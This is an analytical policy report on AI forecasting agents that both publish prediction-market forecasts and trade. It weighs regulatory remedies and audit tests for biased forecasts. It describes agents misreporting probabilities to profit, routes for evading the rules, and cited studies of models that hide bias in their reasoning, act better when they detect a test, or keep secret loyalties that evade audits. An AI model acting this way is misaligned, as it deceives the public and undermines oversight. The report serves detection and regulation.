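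A ban on AI operators trading contracts they publish forecasts about would also have to cover related contracts. A forecast about a March rate cut also moves the price of contracts on how many cuts there will be this year, so an operator could publish the March forecast and trade those contracts instead.

The main drawback is that many companies that pay for their research with trading profits would probably stop publishing. The public would then learn what these companies know only through prices, which reflected less than half of traders' private information in Page and Siemroth's experiments. *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell Ugalde's report for a Canadian policy institute, suggests that governments build their own forecasting capacity without attaching financial stakes to the outcomes. That could replace some of the lost forecasts, but probably not those on the thousands of small questions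 that AI companies can cover cheaply.

Some companies might voluntarily accept a ban on agents that both publish forecasts and trade. Readers have more reason to trust a forecaster that can't profit by misleading them, and a company that sells subscriptions to its forecasts could advertise that its agents don't trade.

### Separate models for forecasting and trading

A company could instead keep both businesses and put a barrier between them, as investment banks do between their analysts and their traders. If the forecasting model has no access to the company's positions and isn't rewarded when they make money, it has no incentive to add a markup in either sequence. The trading team would see each forecast at the same time as the public.

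A developer that hides its trading positions from its AI forecasting model would also have to keep trading profits out of the model's training rewards. Raven-Agent's seven listed positions, for example, were all bets that events would not happen. A forecasting model trained on the profits of a program that always bet this way could learn to publish slightly low probabilities on everything, without ever seeing a position. The developer would also have to stop the model from looking up the company's trades, which are public on a blockchain venue.

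Separation forces the trading team to either do its own research or wait for the published forecast. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because an auditor would need training records and logs of what each model could read. Even with those records, a manager who sees both sides could still change a forecast by hand.

### Caps on positions

Futures markets have long limited how many contracts one trader may hold. A cap directly lowers *x*. If the agent in the examples could trade only 1,000 contracts, its most profitable misreport would shrink from 12.5 percentage points to 1.25, and its gain from lying would fall from $312.50 to about $3. The cap works equally well in both sequences.

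The cap reduces the gain from lying by a larger share than it reduces honest profit. The honest agent that holds its contracts to resolution would expect to make $100 instead of $1,000, a 90% reduction. The gain from lying would fall by 99%, because it grows with the square of the position.

An agent could make up the difference by telling small lies about 100 events, which would again earn it about $313. That would tie up roughly $40,000 instead of $4,000, and each forecast would mislead its readers by only about a point. So the cap would still help, though less than the figures for a single contract suggest.

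The right cap also depends on the market. A thousand contracts hardly matter in a busy Federal Reserve market, but they could dominate a thin one where one persuaded reader moves the price. CFTC staff already ask whether exchanges have designed position limits for each mention contract, and exchanges could also tailor limits to other thin markets. An exchange can easily enforce a cap on one account, but adding up the positions of an operator who trades through several accounts or on several venues is much harder.

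### Waiting periods

An earlier US rule barred brokerage analysts from trading a company's shares from 30 days before they published a report on it until five days after. An operator of an AI forecaster could face similar limits.

A waiting period before publication would prevent last-minute purchases like the options Andrew Left bought shortly before his tweets. But an agent that plans ahead could buy earlier, and an agent that publishes first and then buys would be unaffected.

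A waiting period after publication reduces the gain from lying in both sequences, because the agent has to trade at whatever price holds when the period ends. If the price has returned to its old level, the agent gains nothing. If half of the price move remains, the effect is the same as halving λ, which cuts the gain by three quarters.

Some price moves fade much faster than others. After the June 2024 debate, 18% of the jump in Donald Trump's Polymarket price remained four hours later. If a forecast's effect faded that quickly, a four-hour wait would reduce the gain from $312.50 to about $10. In the small Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, 75% of the distortion remained after a week, so a week's wait at that rate of fading would still leave a gain of about $176. Neither price move came from a published forecast, but the comparison suggests that waiting periods work worst in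 thin markets, where they are most needed.

If an AI forecaster publishes a new probability every hour, a four-hour wait after each one would permanently bar it from trading. If the rule counted only the first forecast, the agent could publish an honest one, wait, and then publish a misleading one just before it trades. A workable rule might let the operator choose fixed publication days and trade only between them, though the agent would then publish less often and react to news more slowly.

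### Holding until resolution

Requiring an agent to hold contracts until they settle would prevent it from buying, publishing and then selling at a profit. Its profit would depend only on what it paid and on the outcome, so publishing a false forecast would only increase its scoring penalty. A rough precedent is the US securities rule that company insiders must hand over profits from buying and selling their company's shares within six months.

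The duty to hold has no effect on an agent that talks the price down and then buys at a discount, because that agent already intends to hold until the payout. The duty could even strengthen one conflict of interest, since an agent that must hold to the end has more reason to influence the outcome.

The rule would also have to treat buying the opposite contract as a sale. Suppose the agent bought YES at 40 cents and its forecast has raised the price to 51.25. It can now buy NO for 48.75 cents. Together the two contracts cost 88.75 cents and always pay $1, so 10,000 pairs earn the same $1,125 as selling the YES contracts. An exchange could detect this within one account, but not if the agent bought NO elsewhere.

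Honest agents couldn't act on new information. If an agent learned that a rate cut had become unlikely, it couldn't sell, and the price would take longer to fall. Market makers, which profit by buying and reselling, couldn't operate without an exemption.

A duty to hold positions would deter more dishonest forecasts if it were combined with a ban on buying for some time after publication. An agent that bought before its first forecast and then had to hold would gain nothing by lying, unless the forecast could change the event itself.

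### Positions shown beside each forecast

Goodell Ugalde proposes that platforms disclose how concentrated positions are and how automated trading affects prices. These disclosures would help people judge a market as a whole, but wouldn't show whether the forecaster they are reading owns a large share of the contracts.

For that, the operator would have to publish its position next to the forecast. Stock promoters and analysts already face duties like this, but AI agents that read forecasts could use something more precise than a standard disclaimer. Each forecast could come with a short data file listing

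- the contract, the venue, the published probability and the time;
- the number of YES or NO contracts that the operator and its affiliates hold;
- any trades the operator plans to make, and when.

A reader's agent could then ignore forecasts from anyone holding more than, say, 1,000 contracts, or compare them with forecasts from people who hold none. The disclosure file needs a permanent link to the forecast, because other websites and AI summaries will often repeat the forecast without the disclosure.

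Disclosure works by lowering λ. If disclosure led the market to close a quarter of the gap instead of half, the best misreport would fall to 6.25 points and the gain to about $78. But advisers in the jar-of-coins experiments exaggerated more after disclosing their incentive. Software that applies a fixed rule may handle the information better than those participants did, but a language model that reads the file along with its other input might not.

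An agent that publishes a forecast before buying would truthfully report a position of zero. The planned-trades line is meant to address this. An operator that says it won't trade for a week and then buys an hour later has made a false statement, which is easier to prosecute under Rule 180.1 than silence. The rules could also require the operator to add its later trades to the forecast page, so that regular readers could see a pattern of buying after publishing.

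The main drawback of disclosure is that other traders can exploit the information. If everyone knows that an agent will sell 10,000 contracts tomorrow, buyers will lower their bids today. Publishing a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 contracts, would reduce this problem but make the disclosure less useful. Kalshi would also have to confirm positions for readers, because they can't look them up on Kalshi the way they can look up a named wallet on a blockchain.

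### Locking in a forecast before anyone sees it

Commit-reveal is a technique that can prove when an agent made a forecast and that nobody changed it afterwards. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest for AI forecasters that uses it. The contest runs through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. Each round works as follows.

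1. A smart contract lists about seven yes/no questions taken from busy Polymarket markets.
2. The agent chooses a probability for each question and a long random number called a salt.
3. The agent feeds the round number, its probabilities and the salt into a hash function, which turns them into a short code. It submits only this code before the deadline. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the forecasts, and changing any forecast would produce a different code.
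4. After the deadline, the smart contract stores Polymarket's prices for comparison.
5. The agent reveals its probabilities and the salt. The smart contract recomputes the code and accepts the forecasts only if it matches.
6. Once the markets resolve, the smart contract reads the outcomes from the same system that Polymarket uses and calculates the scores.

Without the salt, a rival could find the forecast for a single question in a fraction of a second by hashing all 10,001 probabilities the system allows.

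The contest grades agents on their Brier score and on an "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. For example, if the market is at 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the agent 0.04, for an Alpha Score of +0.12. An agent that copies the market gets an Alpha Score of zero. Between January and April 2026, five models competed over 50 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest Alpha Score, +0.0049, but this could be due to chance, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

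Commit-reveal would solve one problem for investigators, because an operator could no longer overwrite an earlier forecast on its website. But it doesn't reveal the agent's positions. An agent can buy 10,000 contracts, commit to a dishonestly high forecast of 62.5%, reveal it and sell. Or it can commit to a dishonestly low forecast of 30%, reveal it and buy. In both cases the code matches the forecast, so nothing in the record looks wrong. The agent can also trade between the commitment and the reveal, when only it knows what it is about to publish.

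The agents in Foresight Arena forecast without trading, but the smart contracts can't detect what an operator does elsewhere. An operator could trade to improve its own Alpha Score. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and the market price is 50 cents. If the operator pushes the price to 60 cents just before the deadline, the market's expected score worsens by 0.01. An agent that forecasts 50% gets an expected Alpha Score of +0.01, about twice Claude's result, without any special knowledge. This would be expensive in the busy markets the contest uses, but a version for thin markets would be vulnerable.

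Public scores are also a weak way to raise *k*, because an agent that lies only occasionally barely changes its average score. If it misreports by 12.5 points on one forecast in a hundred, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's sample-size formula implies that detecting the change would typically take more than five million forecasts.

Locking in information that readers don't see would be more useful. An operator could commit to the agent's private estimate and its position as soon as the model produces the estimate, then reveal both to an auditor or the public a week later. Buyers couldn't exploit the position in the meantime, and the operator couldn't rewrite the estimate after an investigation began. This still wouldn't prove that the operator had listed all its accounts or committed to the estimate the agent actually used.

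### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks and exchanges to identify their customers. "Know your agent" extends the idea to AI agents, so that each has a lasting identity and a person responsible for it.

This idea has some support at the CFTC's advisory committee on innovation, which first met on August 20, 2026. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) reports that participants urged the agency to regulate conduct instead of particular models or tools. One participant cited the fight over source code in Regulation AT as a warning, and recommended that every order be traceable to a responsible person or company, whatever kind of system placed it. Many participants represented companies that such rules would affect, so their support suggests that an identification requirement would meet less resistance than a demand for code.

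Foresight Arena already identifies each agent through ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. Each agent receives a unique token, and a public reputation registry records the agent's results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that this record can't be falsified or selectively reported. That is true of one agent's record, but anyone with a blockchain address can register, so one person can register many agents by creating many addresses.

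An operator could therefore run 20 agents and advertise only the luckiest. Suppose all 20 are exactly as accurate as the market and typically differ from its price by 15 points, with unrelated errors. After 350 forecasts each, the best would have an Alpha Score of about +0.015 by luck alone, three times Claude's. An operator could also replace an agent whose reputation had suffered with a new one. The contest limits each agent to one entry per round but doesn't limit the number of agents.

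A useful identity for an agent would link it to its legal operator, the operator's trading accounts and the site where the agent publishes forecasts. From late 2027, US exchanges must send account files to the CFTC. Adding the agent's model and the address of its forecast page to those files would supply much of the missing information.

Identification doesn't change *x*, and it lowers λ only if readers use it. It mainly makes penalties more likely, in either sequence. If the penalty grows with the square of the misreport, identification raises *k*, and doubling *k* halves the gain from lying to about $156. A fixed fine can do more, because even small lies incur the full amount. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine above $3,125 would make the lie in the examples unprofitable. At 20,000 contracts, the fine would have to exceed $12,500.

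### How the options compare

The dollar figures below refer to the $312.50 gain in the worked examples.

| Option | Buy, publish, sell | Publish, then buy | Main cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on both roles | Stops it | Stops it, if later trades count | Less published research | Easy for known accounts |
| Separate models | Stops it, if rewards are separate too | Same | Duplicated research | Hard for outsiders |
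| Cap of 1,000 contracts | Cuts the gain to $3 per event | Same | 90% less honest profit per event | Easy on one exchange |
| Wait after publication | Cuts the gain to $10 if the effect fades fast, $176 if slowly | Same | Slower reactions to news | Easy if forecasts have reliable timestamps |
| Holding to resolution | Stops it | No effect | Money tied up, and more reason to influence outcomes | Easy on one exchange |
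| Disclosure beside the forecast | Cuts the gain to $78 if it halves λ | Little effect unless it covers later trades | Reveals trading plans | Easy for a named wallet, harder elsewhere |
| Commit-reveal | No direct effect, but preserves evidence | Same | Very small | Very easy |
| Agent identification | Deters it if fines are large enough | Same | Paperwork and less privacy | Depends on how well exchanges verify owners |

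Position caps and a waiting period after publication look like the best starting point for operators that want to keep both publishing and trading. Both work whether an agent trades before or after it publishes, and an exchange can check them without judging whether a forecast was honest. Commit-reveal would make the waiting period easier to enforce by establishing when each forecast was made. None of these options would stop an operator from influencing the outcome.

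### Bills in Congress and comments to the CFTC

Congress has concentrated on what people may bet on and which officials may bet. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, a person's death, war or US military operations. It is the first prediction-market bill to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The ban would apply to people and AI agents alike, because exchanges could not list the contracts. The bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3.

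Most of the other bills also restrict trading by officials or certain kinds of event, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress*. In April 2026, the Senate changed its own rules to forbid senators and their staff from participating in prediction markets.

The Prediction Market Act would extend such a ban to all members of Congress, the president, the vice president and senior executive officials, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *The Prediction Market Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026). It would also create a Retail Advocate, with an ombudsman to connect ordinary traders with the CFTC (Office of Senator McCormick, *The Prediction Market Act of 2026 Section by Section*, 2026). The reasoning behind the trading ban applies quite well to an operator that both publishes forecasts and trades, because both officials and such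 operators can move prices by what they say, though officials usually have far more influence over the outcome.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Andy Kim sponsored one bill that does mention AI, the U.S. Senate's *Prediction Markets Security and Integrity Act of 2026* (2026). It would set federal safeguards against AI-related risks, insider trading and manipulation, according to the law firm Venable's *Prediction Market Legislation Continues to Evolve as Congress Advances New Bills* (2026). The bill would also return oversight of prediction markets to the states, on the view that these markets offer essentially the same service as betting. An operator might then face different rules in each state. Venable also describes the Prediction Markets Are Gambling Act, which would bar registered exchanges from listing sports and casino-style contracts and so remove most of Kalshi's volume.

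Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company, made the most detailed proposal for AI traders in a March letter to the CFTC. Once traders using AI passed a certain volume or frequency of trading, they would have to report to the exchange what their system optimizes for and how its developers trained it. Exchanges would also look for signs of automated trading and share data with one another.

Cline proposes a safe harbor for operators that keep good records. If an operator documented its design choices, tested the system for manipulation in simulated markets, monitored it in use and reported problems, a court or the CFTC would presume that the operator had not intended to manipulate the market. The CFTC could overcome the presumption with evidence of intent. Exchanges would check the documents first, and the CFTC could audit them or approve outside auditors.

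Reporting what the system optimizes for would be useful because it would identify agents trained on trading profit. But the letter covers trading strategies, not published forecasts. An agent that places one order on Monday and another on Tuesday wouldn't show the microsecond patterns that Cline wants exchanges to look for. It could also move a thin market without reaching a volume threshold designed for busy ones. A threshold based on the agent's share of the market, or on the size of its audience, would catch more of these cases.

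Part of the checking procedure also seems unworkable. When an exchange certifies a new contract, it would have to confirm that it holds the documents of every AI trader above the threshold on that contract, but nobody has traded the contract at that point. Exchanges could more easily review each operator once a year.

The platforms' own rules on bots serve other purposes. Metaculus requires bots to forecast without human adjustment, and Public limits its agents to trading rules that the customer has approved. An exchange could build on these rules by requiring operators to register each agent when they apply to connect a program to its order book. According to Cooley, Selig told the August committee that he expected further amendments to the CFTC's rules on exchanges and listings, including clearer expectations for market design. Those amendments could include the registration requirement.

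### The main objections

Any limit on trading may make prices less informative. The CFTC argued in its June proposal that event contracts provide economically useful information. It cited a Federal Reserve study finding that their prices may show the range of likely outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives. PTG (2026), an association of trading firms, told the agency that targeted regulation serves the public better than broad prohibition. Its members profit from trading in these markets, but the point is reasonable. Restrictions that apply only to contracts an operator publicly forecasts would not affect most informed trading.

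How a restriction affects liquidity depends on how the agent trades. An agent that posts standing offers makes it easier for others to trade, and losing it would widen the gap between bids and offers. But an agent that takes other people's offers when it knows more than they do makes trading harder for others, as insiders do.

A rule that stops traders from publishing forecasts would restrict speech directly, so it faces a more serious First Amendment obstacle than a rule that stops publishers from trading, which restricts a transaction. A court might still object that the second rule penalizes people for speaking. That rule would also have to define "publisher", because millions of people own contracts and post their opinions online, and many now use AI to write their posts. A threshold based on audience size or paid subscriptions would exempt most of them. An exchange is a private company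 and can usually impose such conditions on its customers without raising a First Amendment question, unless the government made it do so.

Strict rules in the US could push operators to offshore venues. Finance Magnates' *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market* takes its figures from a consultancy's study that an industry coalition paid for. The researchers estimated Americans' offshore trading indirectly because nobody can directly identify those users, so the total is uncertain. Paradigm (2026), a crypto investment firm, urged the CFTC to leave room for blockchain markets without letting anyone use offshore structures to escape its oversight.

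An AI agent can switch trading venues more easily than a person can, because its operator only has to connect it to another one. Rules imposed on exchanges would therefore be much less effective. A disclosure duty on publishers would work better, because a US company would have to make the disclosures to its readers wherever it traded.

Evasion through affiliates is the hardest problem to solve. A forecasting company could stop trading and let a sister company, a founder or an allied fund trade instead. Counting the positions of everyone who shares in the profits would help, but the CFTC only requires account files to name people with a financial interest of at least 10%. Two companies could also agree to publish misleading forecasts on contracts the other holds, and each could truthfully disclose that it has no position in the contracts it writes about.

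A forecaster could also avoid these restrictions without an affiliate, by selling its forecasts to a trading firm an hour before publishing them in exchange for a share of the firm's profits. Caps, waiting periods and holding rules would not apply because the forecaster would own no contracts, but it would still earn more when its forecast moved the price. To cover this arrangement, a rule would have to address who pays the forecaster and for what, as well as which contracts it owns.

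## How an auditor could test for biased forecasts

Many of these rules deter an operator only if someone can tell whether its agent's forecasts favor its positions. A single forecast can't show this. If the agent publishes 62.5% and the event doesn't happen, it may have exaggerated or just been unlucky. With the right records, an auditor can look for a pattern across many forecasts. An auditor can also run the forecaster again without the position, which is impossible with a human analyst.

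### Which records to keep

An auditor would need

- every forecast and the time it appeared, including forecasts the operator later changed or removed;
- the orders, trades and positions of the operator and its affiliates, on every venue;
- the model version and settings behind each forecast;
- the agent's full instructions, stored notes, search results and any prices it saw;
- the agent's original estimate, before any person or program changed it.

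Sometimes the original estimate settles the matter without any statistics, because an unexplained gap between it and the published forecast is a misreport.

Existing rules cover trading records much better than forecasting records. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Audit trail required* requires registered US exchanges to keep order and trade data. From late 2027, the CFTC's account files should also help auditors link affiliates.

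The closest US equivalent for prompts and model versions is guidance for brokers. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms may want to store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. These suggestions don't apply to a forecasting company that isn't a broker. Some researchers keep such records anyway. Wang and colleagues archived Raven-Agent's forecasts and the prices it saw, and agents in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest can post their full reasoning publicly. Commit-reveal could stop an operator from editing such files later.

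Trading profits are not a good substitute for these records. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting forecast quality separately from returns, because the same probabilities can produce different returns depending on how much the agent bets.

### Comparing errors with positions

The simplest test checks whether an agent's forecasts are too high when it holds YES and too low when it holds NO. For each forecast, the auditor subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the published probability *r*. The auditor multiplies this difference by +1 if the agent held YES and by −1 if it held NO, then averages across all the forecasts.

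Suppose the agent holds YES, believes 50% and publishes 62.5%. The error is −0.375 if the event happens and +0.625 if it doesn't, so the average error is +0.125. An agent that holds NO and publishes 37.5% also averages +0.125 after the change of sign. If forecasts were accurate on average whichever side the agent held, the average would be close to zero.

Individual outcomes are so noisy that the test needs a lot of forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of δ at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

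(2.8σ/δ)²

independent forecasts, where σ is the typical variation in a single error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For events with about a 50% chance, σ is 0.5. A bias of 12.5 percentage points then takes about 126 forecasts to detect, and a bias of two points takes 4,900. For events with about a 5% chance, σ is only 0.22, and a two-point bias takes about 930.

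The auditor needs independent forecasts. If an agent forecasts the same rate cut 126 times, the auditor learns little more than from one forecast, because all 126 are about a single outcome.

The auditor also needs to run the test separately for trades made after publication. If an agent publishes a falsely low forecast and then buys YES, the forecast's error is in the opposite direction from the agent's position. If the auditor combined trades made before and after publication, the two biases could cancel out.

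### Why an honest agent can fail the test

An honest agent can fail this test because its mistakes affect what it buys. Suppose market prices are exactly right, and the agent's estimates differ from them by random errors with a standard deviation of ten points. The agent buys YES when its estimate is too high and NO when its estimate is too low. It publishes what it believes, but every forecast errs in the direction of its position, by about eight points on average. An auditor with around 300 forecasts would probably accuse it of lying.

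Weighting the forecasts by position size makes this worse. If the agent buys more when its estimate is further from the price, the weighted average rises to 12.5 points, the same as for the dishonest agent in the example. The problem also arises in practice, since Raven-Agent was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market.

The false alarm shrinks if the agent knows things the market doesn't. Let *s* be the typical size of the agent's errors and τ the typical size of the market's. If both are normally distributed and independent, the honest agent's average error in the direction of its position is about

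0.8 × *s*²/√(*s*² + τ²).

With ten-point errors on both sides, this is 5.6 points instead of eight. But an auditor can't easily measure *s* and τ, so subtracting the expected false alarm would require a lot of guesswork.

A better solution is to randomize, as Rasooly and Rozzi did with their trades on Manifold. The operator could have a program randomly block half of the agent's intended purchases before the agent publishes its forecasts. Honest errors would be about the same in both groups, so a larger error in the forecasts with completed purchases would have to come from owning the contracts. Detecting a 12.5-point bias this way takes about 251 forecasts in each group, and the operator gives up half of its trades.

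If an agent publishes a forecast and then buys, noise in its private estimate makes dishonesty harder to detect, rather than making an honest forecast look dishonest. The agent still tends to buy YES when its private estimate is too high, and that error partly offsets how far it deliberately lowers the published forecast.

### Running the agent again without its position

When the forecaster is software, the auditor can avoid most of this noise. The auditor takes the saved instructions and information behind a forecast and runs the same model version twice, once with the agent's market position included and once without it. Any mistake in the agent's reading of the news should affect both forecasts, so it mostly cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The calculation doesn't use the event's outcome.

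Suppose the differences between the paired forecasts have a standard deviation of five points (σ = 0.05). By the same formula, the auditor would need about 49 pairs to detect a two-point bias, compared with 4,900 forecasts in the simple test. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for the outcomes.

The auditor can reduce the number of pairs further by comparing a large YES position with an equally large NO position. If each moves the forecast by two points in opposite directions, the gap is four points and 13 pairs are enough. As a control, the auditor can also tell the agent about a position in an unrelated contract. If that changes the forecast just as much, the agent may be reacting to any mention of trading rather than to its financial interest.

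Before running these tests, the auditor should check that rerunning the agent with its real position roughly reproduces its published forecast. If it doesn't, the saved information may be incomplete, or someone may have changed the forecast by hand.

An agent that publishes before it buys has no position to remove, so the auditor would have to remove the trading plan, or the agent's ability to trade, from the instructions.

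### Tests of AI models with conflicting interests

Researchers have used similar comparisons to look for other kinds of bias. In the closest example, *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. The person asking mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

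A model might reasonably have taken the question to be about that company. The researchers therefore also asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models. In this second question, the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic.

In another test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median answer when no donation was at stake, so an unbiased model's answers would favor the good cause about half the time. Answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

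The models' written reasoning was an unreliable guide to this bias. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the good side, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have caught the openly biased models and cleared some of the others. The statistical evidence shows what share of the answers must have been biased, but not which ones, so it could support a finding that an operator's forecasts were biased overall but might not prove that a particular forecast was.

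*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether models favor the person they report to. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company reached a profit target, and two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points larger when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to reach it. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points.

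So and Imas count only the extra 3.8 points as loyalty, because even a neutral adviser might care about missing a target. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.065), and most of the models were small or old. Their control is still a good one for auditors to copy. It was an equipment purchase that couldn't affect the bonus, and they found no sign that the bonus influenced the advice about it.

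Models also follow commercial instructions at users' expense. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encouraged 23 models to favor sponsored airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Gemini 3 Pro did so 74% of the time for customers who seemed wealthy and 27% of the time for those who seemed poor. If a forecasting chatbot varies its answers similarly, an auditor who poses as only one kind of customer could miss the bias.

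Small changes in wording can matter just as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a set of sponsored-recommendation experiments on 12 models and found that adding a short user request removed the effect in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. It also found three implementation failures that the original paper's description wouldn't have prevented. An auditor should therefore use the operator's exact instructions and keep the code for others to check.

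These experiments show that interests mentioned in a model's instructions can bias its answers. None of the models held a position in a prediction market, so the results don't measure how much a trading agent would exaggerate.

### What a rerun can miss

Comparing the agent's forecasts with and without the position in its instructions won't reveal a bias that it learned in training, because both forecasts would have the same bias. For example, an agent whose developer rewarded it for profits on NO contracts may have learned to publish low probabilities. The auditor would need to examine the training rewards or compare the agent with a version from before that training. A difference between the versions wouldn't prove bias, because the training may have made the forecasts more accurate, so the auditor would also have to check both versions' forecasts against outcomes.

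Models can also have preferences that nobody intended. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that language models used for investment analysis have built-in preferences, such as for technology companies over energy companies. An agent with that preference might both overrate technology companies and buy contracts that pay out when they do well. The position-error test would flag the agent, and a rerun would correctly show that its position didn't cause the error, but its forecasts would still mislead readers.

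The agent may be less biased when it recognizes a test. Betley and colleagues found that adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced bias on average. An operator could avoid this problem by running a second copy of the agent alongside the first during normal work. The second copy would have the same information but no position in the market. Neither copy would see an obvious sign of an audit, and the comparison would continue after the auditor left.

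The saved information must include everything the agent used. If the auditor lets the agent search the web again, it may find later news, including the outcome. Tao and colleagues avoided this in ForecastGym by saving the search results. The auditor must also remove every trace of the position. An agent told that it owns nothing might still find a note about last week's purchase or look up its own public wallet.

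### Prices and trades around publication

An event study measures what happens just before and after an event, in this case the publication of a forecast. It can show whether the forecast moved the price and whether the operator profited from the move, but not whether the agent believed its forecast.

For each forecast, the auditor compares the price ten minutes before publication with the price ten minutes after, and divides the change by the original gap between forecast and price. The average over many forecasts is an estimate of λ, which was 0.5 in the rate-cut example. If prices normally vary by about two cents over 20 minutes, the auditor needs about 32 forecasts to detect an average effect of one cent.

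The auditor can then look at the operator's own trades. Suppose the operator sells during 5% of all ten-minute periods but sold within ten minutes of publishing 12 of its last 40 forecasts. Chance alone would produce about two such sales, and the probability of 12 or more is below one in two million. But the operator may have sold because of news that also prompted the forecast. Publishing each forecast after a random delay of up to an hour would help the auditor tell whether sales follow the news or the publication, because the delay wouldn't affect when news arrives.

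A price that later falls back is another possible sign of bias because it suggests that the forecast contained little lasting information, although an honest forecast can also cause an overreaction. The strongest case would combine suspicious timing with a paired rerun showing that the agent's position raised its forecast.

### Who could run the audit

The operator has the easiest access to the records and could run these tests every day, but it has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside firm would be more independent, although the operator would normally choose and pay it.

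| Auditor | What it can examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Public forecasts, prices and outcomes, and positions in known blockchain wallets | Kalshi positions and private instructions |
| The exchange | Orders and account owners on its own platform | Trades on other venues, and the agent's logs unless its rules require them |
| The CFTC | Trading records from registered exchanges, and the operator's files by subpoena | Anything the operator didn't save |
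| A firm hired by the operator | Whatever the operator agrees to share | Accounts and files the operator hides |

A paired rerun also requires the model that made the original forecasts. If the operator rents its model from another company, that company must keep the old version available, or the auditor will be testing a different model.

Auditors who can only chat with a model often miss deliberately hidden behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have a hidden behavior and to deny it. An AI auditor with ordinary chat access identified the behavior about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to just over 50%. The auditor often missed behavior that appeared only in certain situations, including secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) likewise found that chat-only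 audits mostly failed unless the auditor knew whom the model favored. Checking the training data worked better.

Knowing who might benefit from a biased forecast should make a trading agent easier to audit, because the auditor can calculate which direction of error would be profitable. The auditor can also recreate the situation in which the agent made each forecast, instead of guessing what might trigger the bias. But the auditor needs the operator's logs to do this, and an exchange could require access to them as a condition of connecting an agent to its order book.
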